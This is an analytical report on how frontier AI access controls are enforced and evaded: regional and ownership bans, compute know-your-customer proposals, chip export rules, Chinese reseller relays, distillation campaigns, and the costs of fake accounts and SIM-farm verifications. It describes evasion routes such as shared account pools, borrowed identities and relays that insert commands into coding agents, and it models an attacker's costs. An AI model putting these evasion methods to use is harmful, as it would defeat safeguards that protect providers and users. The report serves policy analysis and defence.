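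With several months' notice, Anthropic could have done better by requiring business customers to certify which of their staff were American and cutting off access for everyone who didn't reply. Its cyber program similarly requires business customers to attest to background checks. Employers, who have the records, would then have done the checking, and the accuracy of the results would have depended on their honesty.

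The June 26 letter avoided the problem. The government named about a hundred organizations and allowed their foreign employees access regardless of nationality. The seller only had to recognise those organizations as customers, which it could do. OpenAI took a similar approach that month when it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

A working nationality check would also probably have achieved little. It would have been much better at excluding the two engineers in Ohio than at stopping criminals or foreign intelligence services. An American criminal would have kept his access, and a foreign intelligence service would have needed only one cooperative American with an account. Anyone can use a jailbreak once they know it.

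### Customer checks at the level of chips

A company that can't buy access to Claude can train its own model or run one someone else has published. Both require many advanced chips, which a company can rent by the hour from a cloud provider without importing any. Some proposals therefore call for checking customers at the data center.

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but the restrictions did not cover renting the same chips remotely. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes closing this gap with customer checks like those used by banks. The checks would apply to the few customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model. Cloud providers would verify these customers, keep records, and report high-risk ones to the government.

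The trigger would be the total number of calculations a customer buys. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already know roughly what this figure is and can calculate it without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have exceeded that threshold at the time. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms can produce the same model with less computing.

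A customer approaching the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, and the name, nationality, home address and ID number of every beneficial owner. This is far more than Anthropic now asks of a business. US financial regulators define a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check the answers against government registries, ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was subletting it to.

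Those answers would reveal the Shanghai company's control of the Munich firm, but they might miss the investors in the Dublin start-up. If each of the three investors has its own sole owner, with no other control over the start-up, each owner's indirect stake is only 20%, below the 25% threshold.

Egan and Heim treat location as one sign of risk among many. An internet address in a country of concern, or heavy data traffic to and from one, would count towards a "high-risk" profile, as would unclear funding and directors' current ties to research institutions in such a country. This seems a better use of weak evidence than a rule based on the address alone.

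A company could evade the scheme by dividing a $50 million training run into ten contracts of $5 million, in different names or with different providers. Banks have faced the same problem. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people began splitting larger sums across days and accounts, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Egan and Heim expect each compute provider to spot one party posing as several customers, and suggest that providers share information to catch purchases spread among them. They note that US competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other.

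A provider also can't easily confirm what the chips are doing. Training a model and serving one to users both need a lot of computing, and some cloud services are designed so that the provider can't see a customer's data. The number of chips and how they are connected give some indication of their use. Egan and Heim's proposal excludes large-scale use of finished models, so it wouldn't cover someone who only wanted to run an existing model.

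In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 applies to the supply of chips instead. According to BIS (2026), that rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power from data centers in third countries.

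Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard for AI training in 2023.

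The threshold appears to apply to the total computing power a data center provides to all such companies. If a data center in Malaysia rents 2.5 million units to each of six Chinese start-ups, the total is 15 million and its chips need a license, even though each start-up is far below the threshold. Splitting one Chinese customer into six would therefore not avoid the license requirement unless some of the six could pass as non-Chinese. The rule also combines data centers that are networked to work as one, but a customer that spread its work over unconnected sites could stay below the threshold at each.

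Data centers that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Operators therefore need to identify their tenants' parent companies and keep checking for changes. Morrison Foerster advised operators to review their customer checks promptly.

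BIS also uses individual export licenses to get information about buyers' customer checks, which the buyers carry out themselves. An exporter that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China or Macau has to describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and list any intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

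### For and against regional bans

Anthropic's main argument for its ownership rule is that some governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A subsidiary in Munich may be unable to refuse an instruction from its parent, even if its own managers want no involvement with any military. Monitoring can't address this risk in advance, because the firm may behave impeccably until it receives the instruction. Checking who owns the firm makes sense if the risk comes from whoever can give it orders.

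The argument is stronger for some uses than for others. A government that takes over a customer's account doesn't get the model itself, and the seller can close the account once it finds out. Egan and Heim make a similar point in favor of renting chips to Chinese companies: a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and shut it off, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. But a seller can't recall a model's answers, so a company that has already collected millions of them for distillation can keep training on them after the seller closes its account. Anthropic also gave distillation as a reason for the rule.

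Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of that business would go to competitors. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor the rule, because it would prefer that Chinese rivals not learn from its models.

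The same report says that the absence of American chatbots has spurred Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own. Egan and Heim expected that a blanket ban on cloud access would likewise push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. They also expected that American cloud companies would lose customers and that the US government would no longer be able to see what those customers were doing. These predictions are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much difference a ban makes, because Alibaba and Baidu would have had good reasons to build AI models even if ChatGPT had been available in China.

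How much a ban withholds depends on what other available models can do. Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit demonstration. Barring every foreigner from Fable could therefore hardly have kept that ability from China. But Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so for as long as that lead lasted, a ban on Mythos withheld abilities that users could not get elsewhere.

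Honest customers bear much of the burden. The Munich firm loses Claude if it describes its ownership accurately, even if it only wants help with invoicing software, while a competitor that lies about its ownership may keep its access for months. The firm's engineers can't regain access through good conduct, because the rule depends on who owns their employer, so they would have to change jobs. Anthropic would answer, correctly, that it can't tell which subsidiary will receive an order from its parent's government, but most of the people the rule excludes would never have done any harm.

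Bans also worry customers who aren't the target. The June shutdown created uncertainty among US allies, who lost tools they were using for cyber defense. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Like Anthropic in its distrust of Chinese-owned firms, they were worried about a company that has to obey its government. A ban limited to a few hostile states would alarm them less than an order against all foreigners. But foreign customers choosing a supplier now have to consider that the US government cut off every foreign user on a Friday evening, and that it reserved the right to do so again in the letter lifting the controls.

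## Resellers, proxy services and borrowed accounts

Many of the people these bans exclude still use Claude by buying access from someone who has an account. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to American models, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

### Authorised and unauthorised resale

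Reselling a closed model can be legitimate. AWS sells Claude with Anthropic's agreement, and some security firms have Anthropic's approval to use its models on clients' behalf. OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models through one API, discloses where it sends its customers' requests.

Unauthorised resellers usually conceal where their access comes from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells access in restricted regions, uses its own credentials rather than the buyer's, and doesn't document its source. The researchers identified 17 of these services. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration.

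Most AI services restrict at least part of this business. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied 513 open-source projects that turn free access, meant for people using a website or app, into an API for other software. One project used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot for programming. Of the 62 AI services whose terms they could read, 50 restricted redistribution and 48 restricted account sharing, but only 35 restricted holding several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly.

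People can also get API access through stolen keys and lent accounts, with or without a reseller. A thief who uses a stolen key runs up a bill for the customer who owns it, and that customer will probably complain when the bill arrives. Someone who rents out an account won't complain, because they agreed to the arrangement, so lent accounts are harder for the provider to find.

### How a relay works

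The buyer sends requests to the reseller's server, called a relay, instead of to the model's maker. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the relay checks a key that the reseller issued, chooses an account from a pool, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. The relay then returns the answer and records how much the buyer used. Chinese developers call these services "transfer stations". They can use them without a foreign bank card or a VPN and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

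Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes where the accounts come from. Merchants open new ones in bulk to collect free credit, or buy them at corporate and student discounts. Other people sell quota they don't need. Resellers also divide a flat-price subscription among several users, because the same usage would cost far more at the API's per-token rates. Some accounts run on stolen credit cards, but Qian couldn't establish how many.

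If an account needs to pass an ID check, suppliers can try forged documents and synthetic video, or recruit a real person. Qian writes that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people willing to complete the check. She relies on informal conversations and desk research, which are evidence that the practice exists but not of how common it is.

Few businesses do all of this themselves. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), by a team that trains AI models for cybersecurity, describes a market of wholesalers, agents who resell to one another, and relays of different sizes. The team studied this market to get cheaper access to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. If Anthropic closes one relay, the wholesalers still have their accounts and the customers still want Claude.

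### What the model's maker sees

If forty programmers in Shanghai share an account through a relay server in Singapore, Anthropic sees one busy customer in Singapore. A relay can also spread one bulk collector's requests over thousands of accounts, so that each appears to belong to a light user.

Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An account in such a network might carry a student's homework question one minute and part of a competitor's data collection the next, so neither the account nor its registered owner corresponds to a single user.

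A check made only at sign-up can't prevent people from selling or renting out verified accounts. Suppose a user passes the passport and selfie checks, then sells the login that afternoon. Anthropic's information about the user would still be accurate. Anthropic could ask for another selfie a month later, which would catch the buyer if the original user no longer cooperated, but not if the original user was renting out the account and was still available to take the selfie.

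Banning the account doesn't accomplish much either. The relay moves its customers to another account, and they may notice only a brief interruption. Some illicit vendors provide customer support when an account closes, according to Okta, a company that sells login and identity software. Qian says suppliers can set up a replacement relay within hours. API sellers therefore need to detect suspicious patterns of use as well as check names.

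Some users in barred countries never face an ID check. Qian says she can still use Claude from mainland China without triggering one.

She also argues that the same methods could help a terrorist use a frontier model without leaving a trail. The worry is fair for tracing people and for monitoring that relies on an account's history, but a relay doesn't remove the model's own safeguards. The same classifiers check a request for help with a pathogen whether it arrives directly or through a relay, and an ordinary account in a reseller's pool gives access only to the public version of the model. To sell the less restricted abilities, a reseller would need an account from one of the vetted programs, which would be harder to replace after a ban.

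### How large the market is

The best count of relays comes from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for security threats. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the total later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 relays used 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so pressure on a single host wouldn't shut down the market.

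A relay is a server running free software, and some developers in China have built relays for their own use to keep their data away from resellers. The 80,000 relays therefore probably represent far fewer than 80,000 businesses. But one relay can serve many people. Team Cymru found more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to a cluster of 304 relays in the US. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

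The researchers also found 17 relays that sent requests directly to Anthropic's API. These uploaded about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru considered this compatible with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the requests, so it couldn't confirm distillation. Ordinary programming would also upload far more than it downloads, because coding tools send long files and the conversation so far with each new request. A distiller mainly wants answers, so the ratio seems to fit programming at least as well as distillation.

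In Hou and colleagues' data, 93% of the projects dated from 2026, which suggests that the trade in free access is new and growing quickly. This may overstate the growth, because projects stop working when a website changes and their developers may then delete them. Only 19% of the routes to a model involved choosing or rotating among accounts, so a limit on accounts per person would do little about the rest.

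Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency). Payments from wallets it suspected belonged to Chinese users rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. Buyers may have been eager to try the models, but Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause. The company sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It also attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government, though the rule that normally keeps them off Claude is Anthropic's own.

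### Prices, and whether buyers get the right model

Qian reports a usual price of one yuan, roughly 14 US cents, for tokens that officially cost a dollar. Discounts range from 70% to 90%. Cheap accounts explain part of the discount, but a reseller can also save money by supplying a worse model without telling the buyer, who sees only the answer and a model label that the reseller controls.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether shadow APIs serve the models they advertise between September and December 2025. They compared 24 combinations of three popular shadow APIs and eight models with the official APIs. A fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to a set of test questions, failed to match 11 of the 24 to the advertised model. In another three, the tool identified the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. The tool was right 96% of the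 time on services the researchers had set up themselves.

The fingerprints are better at detecting that a model has been substituted than at identifying the substitute. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that the tool identified as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But the model they sold scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which is unlikely for a model that small. The tool may have misidentified the substitute, or the services may have switched between models.

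A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still perform worse than the official API. Fingerprinting suggested that all three services supplied the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, against 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers reduced the model's reasoning before it answered, to save money.

A year later, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. For each model, they selected 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more.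 At one cheap relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 70% of the questions correctly, against 99% through Anthropic.

Those results suggest that cheap relays are worse, but a gap at least that large between the groups would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, though with only three services they could easily have missed one. Buyers can't rely on a high price as a sign of honesty, since one of the three services charged seven times the official price for a model whose fingerprint matched a different model.

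Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later. Six relays looked suspicious both times, but seven of the 35 relay-and-model pairs they retested changed status, so a buyer who checks a relay once learns little about how it will behave a month later. The researchers also simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of a cheaper sibling, GPT-6 Luna, and detected this partial substitution only 4% of the time. A flag doesn't prove substitution either, since a relay can also change the answers by adding its own instructions to each request.

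Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could compare charges with account balances at six relays, and all six charged for the number of tokens they reported, which at one relay included extra tokens. If a relay charged a tenth of the official price and added 4,200 tokens to a 1,000-token request, the buyer would pay about half the official price for that input. With 60,000 extra tokens, the buyer would pay about six times the official price.

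Neither study's sample represents the whole market. Zhang and colleagues found the services they studied through academic papers and software repositories. Wu and colleagues tested from the US and required English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, which excluded many services that a programmer in Shanghai would use.

### The buyers and their data

Qian lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the customers, and most of them seem to want the same things from Claude as other users. Buying their own account is risky in China. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* says people there frequently report that Anthropic suspended their accounts without warning, even though they had taken care to hide their location. A relay passes that risk to the reseller, who has other accounts.

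Researchers use relays too. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers with published code from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team traced those services through other code and found 187 papers that relied on them.

Such papers may report results for a model their authors never used. When one method for tricking models into harmful answers was tested, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the versions from the three shadow APIs scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used one of them would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was. Zhang and colleagues don't consider using a shadow API misconduct in itself, since many of these researchers have no official access. They suggest that co-authors in supported countries run the queries instead.

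The connections from the buyer to the relay and from the relay to the model's maker are both encrypted, but the relay has to decrypt each request to forward it, so its operator can read and keep everything. For a programmer, that could include an employer's unpublished code and any passwords in it. Qian reports warnings among Chinese developers about fraud and blackmail based on leaked conversations.

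Coding agents add a more immediate danger because they carry out the commands that come back. A dishonest relay can insert its own command, and the buyer's computer may run it with the buyer's full permissions. Liu and colleagues examined 428 of these relays, also called routers, and found nine that inserted malicious commands and 18 that misused credentials passing through them (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). Wu and colleagues found no confirmed insertions in 3,332 responses, but their requests were simple and isolated, and gave an attacker little to steal. A relay that waits for a valuable target would have gone undetected.

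People who take identity checks for others in exchange for a little money may fare worst. Qian notes that a criminal who has someone's passport photo and a recording of their selfie can try to use these to open a bank account, and the person pictured would face the consequences.

### Disclosures about distillation

The most serious accusation against the relay market is that Chinese AI companies use it to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, points out that distillation also has authorised uses and that OpenAI sells tools for it to business customers.

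Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure about the 24,000 fraudulent accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also describes what each company sought. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade responses against a rubric, and rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

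Moonshot made more than 3.4 million exchanges with only "hundreds" of accounts, or over 3,400 per account. This matters for any plan to limit each person to one account, because a big company could find several hundred willing people far more easily than 24,000.

Anthropic said fraudulent accounts most often got in through its programs for education, security research and start-ups. It has tightened verification for all three.

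In a letter to two US senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its AI lab of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind against the company. Over those 45 days, the total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an enthusiastic human user could easily reach.

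Other American companies have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Uren (2026) noted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google also made a disclosure in February.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic publicly, or to journalists' questions, when TechInformed covered the allegations in February. Reuters saw the letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). This confirms what Anthropic told the senators, but not that the accusation is true.

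Anthropic is not a neutral source. It competes with all four companies, and it argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. It published an approximation of one prompt but no logs for outsiders to examine. Some of its evidence would still be hard to explain away. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Requests for written-out reasoning also look more like attempts to collect training data than like an engineer getting help with a bug.

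US agencies have since repeated the charge. The White House issued a memo in April about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese entities, and the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning in September. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities, so these statements may be based partly on its data and may not be fully independent confirmation.

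Qian accepts that distillation happens but thinks Anthropic and the White House have misunderstood the proxy networks. They present the networks as designed by a few AI labs for distillation, whereas she describes a public market in which the labs are just some of the many customers. If she is right, a figure like 24,000 accounts may reflect the size of the resellers more than the activity of the labs. The 20,000-account network that Anthropic found supports her view, because it also served unrelated customers.

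Her account also suggests that a lab could distill Claude without sending it any requests. Relay operators can keep complete records of their customers' work, including long programming sessions in which a human confirmed that the answer was right, which would be excellent training data. Several Chinese developers described resellers who use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from selling the logs. Qian couldn't verify how common this is, but collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin do circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. If a lab bought its data this way, Anthropic would see only programmers asking for help with their code and would have no reason to check the lab's identity.

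## What it costs an attacker to hold many accounts

Whether a lab collects Claude's answers itself or buys them from a reseller, someone has to keep many accounts open. Limits on each account restrain that person only if getting another account is expensive.

### Strangers on a network

Douceur wrote in 2002 about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another with no company in charge. To guard against falsified results, such a network gives the same job to several machines and compares their results. This check fails if one person runs all of the machines under different names.

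In his model, computers know each other only through messages. With nobody to certify newcomers, a computer can test them itself or rely on others to vouch for them. A test can show that two newcomers are separate computers only if one computer couldn't do the work of both in time. For example, the tester might send each newcomer a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute to solve, and require the answer within a minute. Someone with a hundred times the computing power could still pass as a hundred newcomers. The tester must also send all the puzzles at the same time, because otherwise a single laptop could solve them one after another and pass as any number of newcomers.

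Vouching doesn't help much. If a network admits anyone whom ten existing members vouch for, an attacker with ten identities inside can use them to admit as many more as the attacker likes. If the members don't coordinate their tests, an attacker with one ordinary laptop can also present a different identity to each group of ten, getting a hundred false identities into a network of 1,000 honest members. The defence works only if everyone has computers of nearly equal power and tests everyone else at once, which doesn't happen in a large network.

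Douceur's proof doesn't apply to an AI company, because the company is the central authority for its own accounts. It sees every sign-up and can demand evidence from outside the conversation, compare new customers with old ones, and close accounts.

But the company mostly relies on phone carriers, banks and passport offices to establish who its customers are, and they issue numbers, cards and documents for their own reasons. Douceur warned that a system relying on such an authority can lose its protection when the authority changes something for unrelated reasons. His example was a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. A proposed privacy feature would have made those addresses much less useful as identification. Similarly, a carrier that starts selling phone numbers cheaply by the thousand weakens every phone check that accepts them.

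### The market for phone verifications

Anyone who opens a Claude account has to type in a code that Anthropic sends by text message. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* says there is no way to skip this step. The number must come from a country where Anthropic offers Claude, and the company refuses landlines and internet-based numbers such as Google Voice. OpenAI generally lets people use ChatGPT without a phone check but requires one before a customer's first API key, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*

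Businesses sell ways around this kind of check. They run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards, receive the verification codes and pass them to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 online platforms.

The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the ten largest. The index uses data from four of these at a time, with others in reserve. A script collects each vendor's price and available stock for every combination of country and platform, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock. The index therefore measures asking prices, which may differ from what buyers pay. A determined buyer can also look for accounts priced below the average.

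The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports worldwide average prices per fake account from July 2024 to July 2025 of $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications, under cloud infrastructure with Amazon Web Services. The published averages don't include a price for OpenAI, but the methodology page puts a typical verification on any platform at around 50 cents.

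Prices vary more between countries than between platforms. A verification averaged $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy them. A government can therefore make fake accounts more expensive without the platforms doing anything. Russia has since banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications on Russian numbers. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

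Japan's high price does little to protect an AI company that also accepts British numbers, though. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before a national election, verifications rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because users of those apps can see which country a number belongs to, so a foreign influence campaign needs local numbers. The team found no such link for Facebook, where an account registered in one country can post about another's politics. Only the company sees the number behind a Claude account, so an attacker can use numbers from the cheapest country the company accepts, unless it also checks that the number fits the customer's card and internet address.

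A low price doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Virtual numbers explain much of the difference, because platforms have learned to recognise and block them, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. Anthropic doesn't accept internet numbers, which should push attackers towards SIM-card numbers that work more often but are more expensive. Still, even if buyers had to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would only raise the cost of a ten-cent verification to about 48 cents.

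### Several accounts on one number

Anthropic lets one phone number verify at most three Claude accounts. OpenAI sets the same limit for API keys, with no exceptions, according to *How many times can I use the same phone number*. An attacker can spread the price of a number over three accounts, and the same SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of other platforms. Vendors recover most of the card's cost by selling verifications for popular apps such as Facebook, and they sell verifications for other platforms cheaply.

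*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a company would overestimate an attacker's costs if it ignored this sharing and assumed one number per account. It uses prices for fake Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A single verification code cost $0.14, while a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42 and could support at least five accounts. Each account also needed about half a cent's worth of other supplies, such as an email address. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with a separate code for each. With shared SIM cards they would cost $5.38 or $2.02, depending on the price of a card. The company's estimate would therefore be 1.6 to 4.3 times the actual cost.

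If a SIM card costs $0.42, a limit of three accounts per number brings the card's cost per account to $0.14, the same as a code, which removes the saving from using a card instead of buying codes. If the card costs $0.14, the saving remains. Maleki and colleagues repeated the calculation with the Cambridge prices for verification codes and concluded that, in the US, only a limit of one account per number would remove the saving. Their result is a rough guide because it combines recent code prices with SIM prices more than a decade old.

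At the higher SIM price, a fixed charge on every account would have to raise an honest person's cost from about 15 cents to 34 cents to bring the overestimate down to a factor of 1.2. A limit of three accounts per number reduces the overestimate further and adds nothing to that person's cost.

Phone verification also burdens legitimate users who need several accounts. In *Unable to use API, phone number reached max uses*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a paying customer asked whether people who changed jobs were supposed to buy a new phone each time, and what consultants with several clients should do. People without a mobile phone can't open a Claude account at all. Both groups would gladly pay the ten cents an attacker pays to get around the check, but they have no legitimate way to do so.

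### A model of the attacker's bill

Whether ten cents is a lot depends on how much an attacker gets from each account. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense? (2026)* treats the number of queries a distiller can make as a budget that depends on the distiller's money and the provider's quotas, rate limits and detection of suspicious behavior. Adding the price of identities to that budget takes only a little algebra.

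Suppose each identity costs *c* dollars, the API price is *p* dollars per token, and an account yields *T* tokens before the seller closes it. An attacker who wants *V* tokens needs *V/T* accounts, rounded up. The total bill is

*Vp* + (*V/T*) × *c* = *Vp* × (1 + *c/(pT)*)

Identity checks add a surcharge of *c/(pT)*, as a fraction of the ordinary price. This fraction doesn't depend on *V*, so an attacker who doubles *V* pays the same percentage surcharge.

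The figures below are illustrative. The token price is $40 per million, the output price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If each account yields 5 million tokens, its API bill is $200. The last column shows the cost of the identities needed to get a billion tokens, for which the API bill is $40,000.

| Identity | Tokens per account | Surcharge | Identities for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
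| Phone check, $0.10 | 5 million | 0.05% | 200, costing $20 |
| Borrowed identity, $50 | 5 million | 25% | 200, costing $10,000 |
| Company, $2,000 | 5 million | 1,000% | 200, costing $400,000 |
| Company, $2,000 | 500 million | 10% | 2, costing $4,000 |

A phone check is too cheap to matter here, since it would add only 2.5% even at the Japanese price of $4.93. A company is prohibitively expensive if the seller closes its account after 5 million tokens, but affordable if the account lasts for 500 million. The seller can raise the surcharge by making each identity more expensive or by reducing the number of tokens an attacker gets from each account. Halving *T* has the same effect as doubling *c*.

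Prices for better identities are harder to find than prices for phone checks. *SoK* (2023), a survey of ways to verify people online, used rough estimates of $200 for a fake ID and $25 to $300 for a fake credit card. If an attacker used 5 million tokens per account, buying a fake ID for each account would double the bill. These estimates don't show whether either would pass an AI company's checks.

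Anthropic attributed campaigns totaling 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts to three Chinese labs. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, which is a guess, the collection would cost $1.28 million at $40 per million tokens. Phone checks at ten cents per account would add $2,400. Borrowed identities at $50 each would add $1.2 million and nearly double the bill, though a company training a frontier model might well pay it.

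How much an identity adds to an attacker's costs also depends on the assumed token price. Fable charges only $8 per million input tokens, so an attacker who sends four tokens for each one received pays an average of $14.40 per million. Five million tokens then cost $72, and a $50 identity adds 69% to that cost instead of 25%.

Some attackers pay much less than the list price, for instance by dividing up a flat-price subscription. If their tokens cost a tenth as much, 5 million cost $20, and the $50 identity adds 250%. That increase may not deter the attacker, who still pays only $70 for what an ordinary API customer gets for $200. The identity could cost up to $180 before the attacker paid more than that customer. A company barred from buying at any price might pay even more.

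Free credit can make the cost of an identity negative. If a new account came with $5 of credit and needed only a ten-cent phone check, each fake account would net its owner up to $4.90 in tokens. The seller can fix this by giving away less than an identity costs, or by asking for better evidence of identity before giving any credit. Honest newcomers would then have less chance to try the product before paying.

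For an attacker who needs only one account, the total price matters more than the percentage an identity adds to it. Getting 100,000 tokens of help with a pathogen would cost $4, so a $50 identity adds 1,250%, but a total of $54 won't deter anyone planning a mass poisoning. The added cost would also do little to stop a barred company that wants Claude for its programmers. If the company in the table lasted a year and used 500 million tokens a month, its $2,000 identity would add less than 1% to a bill of $240,000.

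### Capping what each account can spend

Anthropic's monthly spending caps limit *T* directly. A Start-tier account can spend up to $500 a month, which buys 12.5 million tokens of Fable's output, ignoring the cost of input. A $50 identity therefore adds at least 10% to the bill for an account that lasts one month, but 0.8% if the account lasts a year and reaches its cap every month.

The caps matter more for the $2,000 company. It must spend $20,000 before its identity cost falls to 10% of its spending, which would take 40 months on the Start tier and 20 on Build. On the Scale tier, where the cap is $200,000, it could spend that much in the first month. The attacker's chance of keeping identity costs low therefore depends heavily on how quickly an account can move to a higher tier.

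Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says that no deposit or purchase moves an account to a higher tier, though customers who use at least half their current limits can ask for higher ones. An attacker therefore has to keep an account in good standing for a while. The attacker can still make use of the tokens that build up the account's history.

A market may also develop for API accounts with a history, as it has for social media accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found median prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, thousands of times the price of a phone verification. Buyers were paying partly for followers, which API accounts don't have. But an attacker might still pay a good deal for an API account with a $200,000 monthly cap, to avoid waiting for a new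 account to qualify for one.

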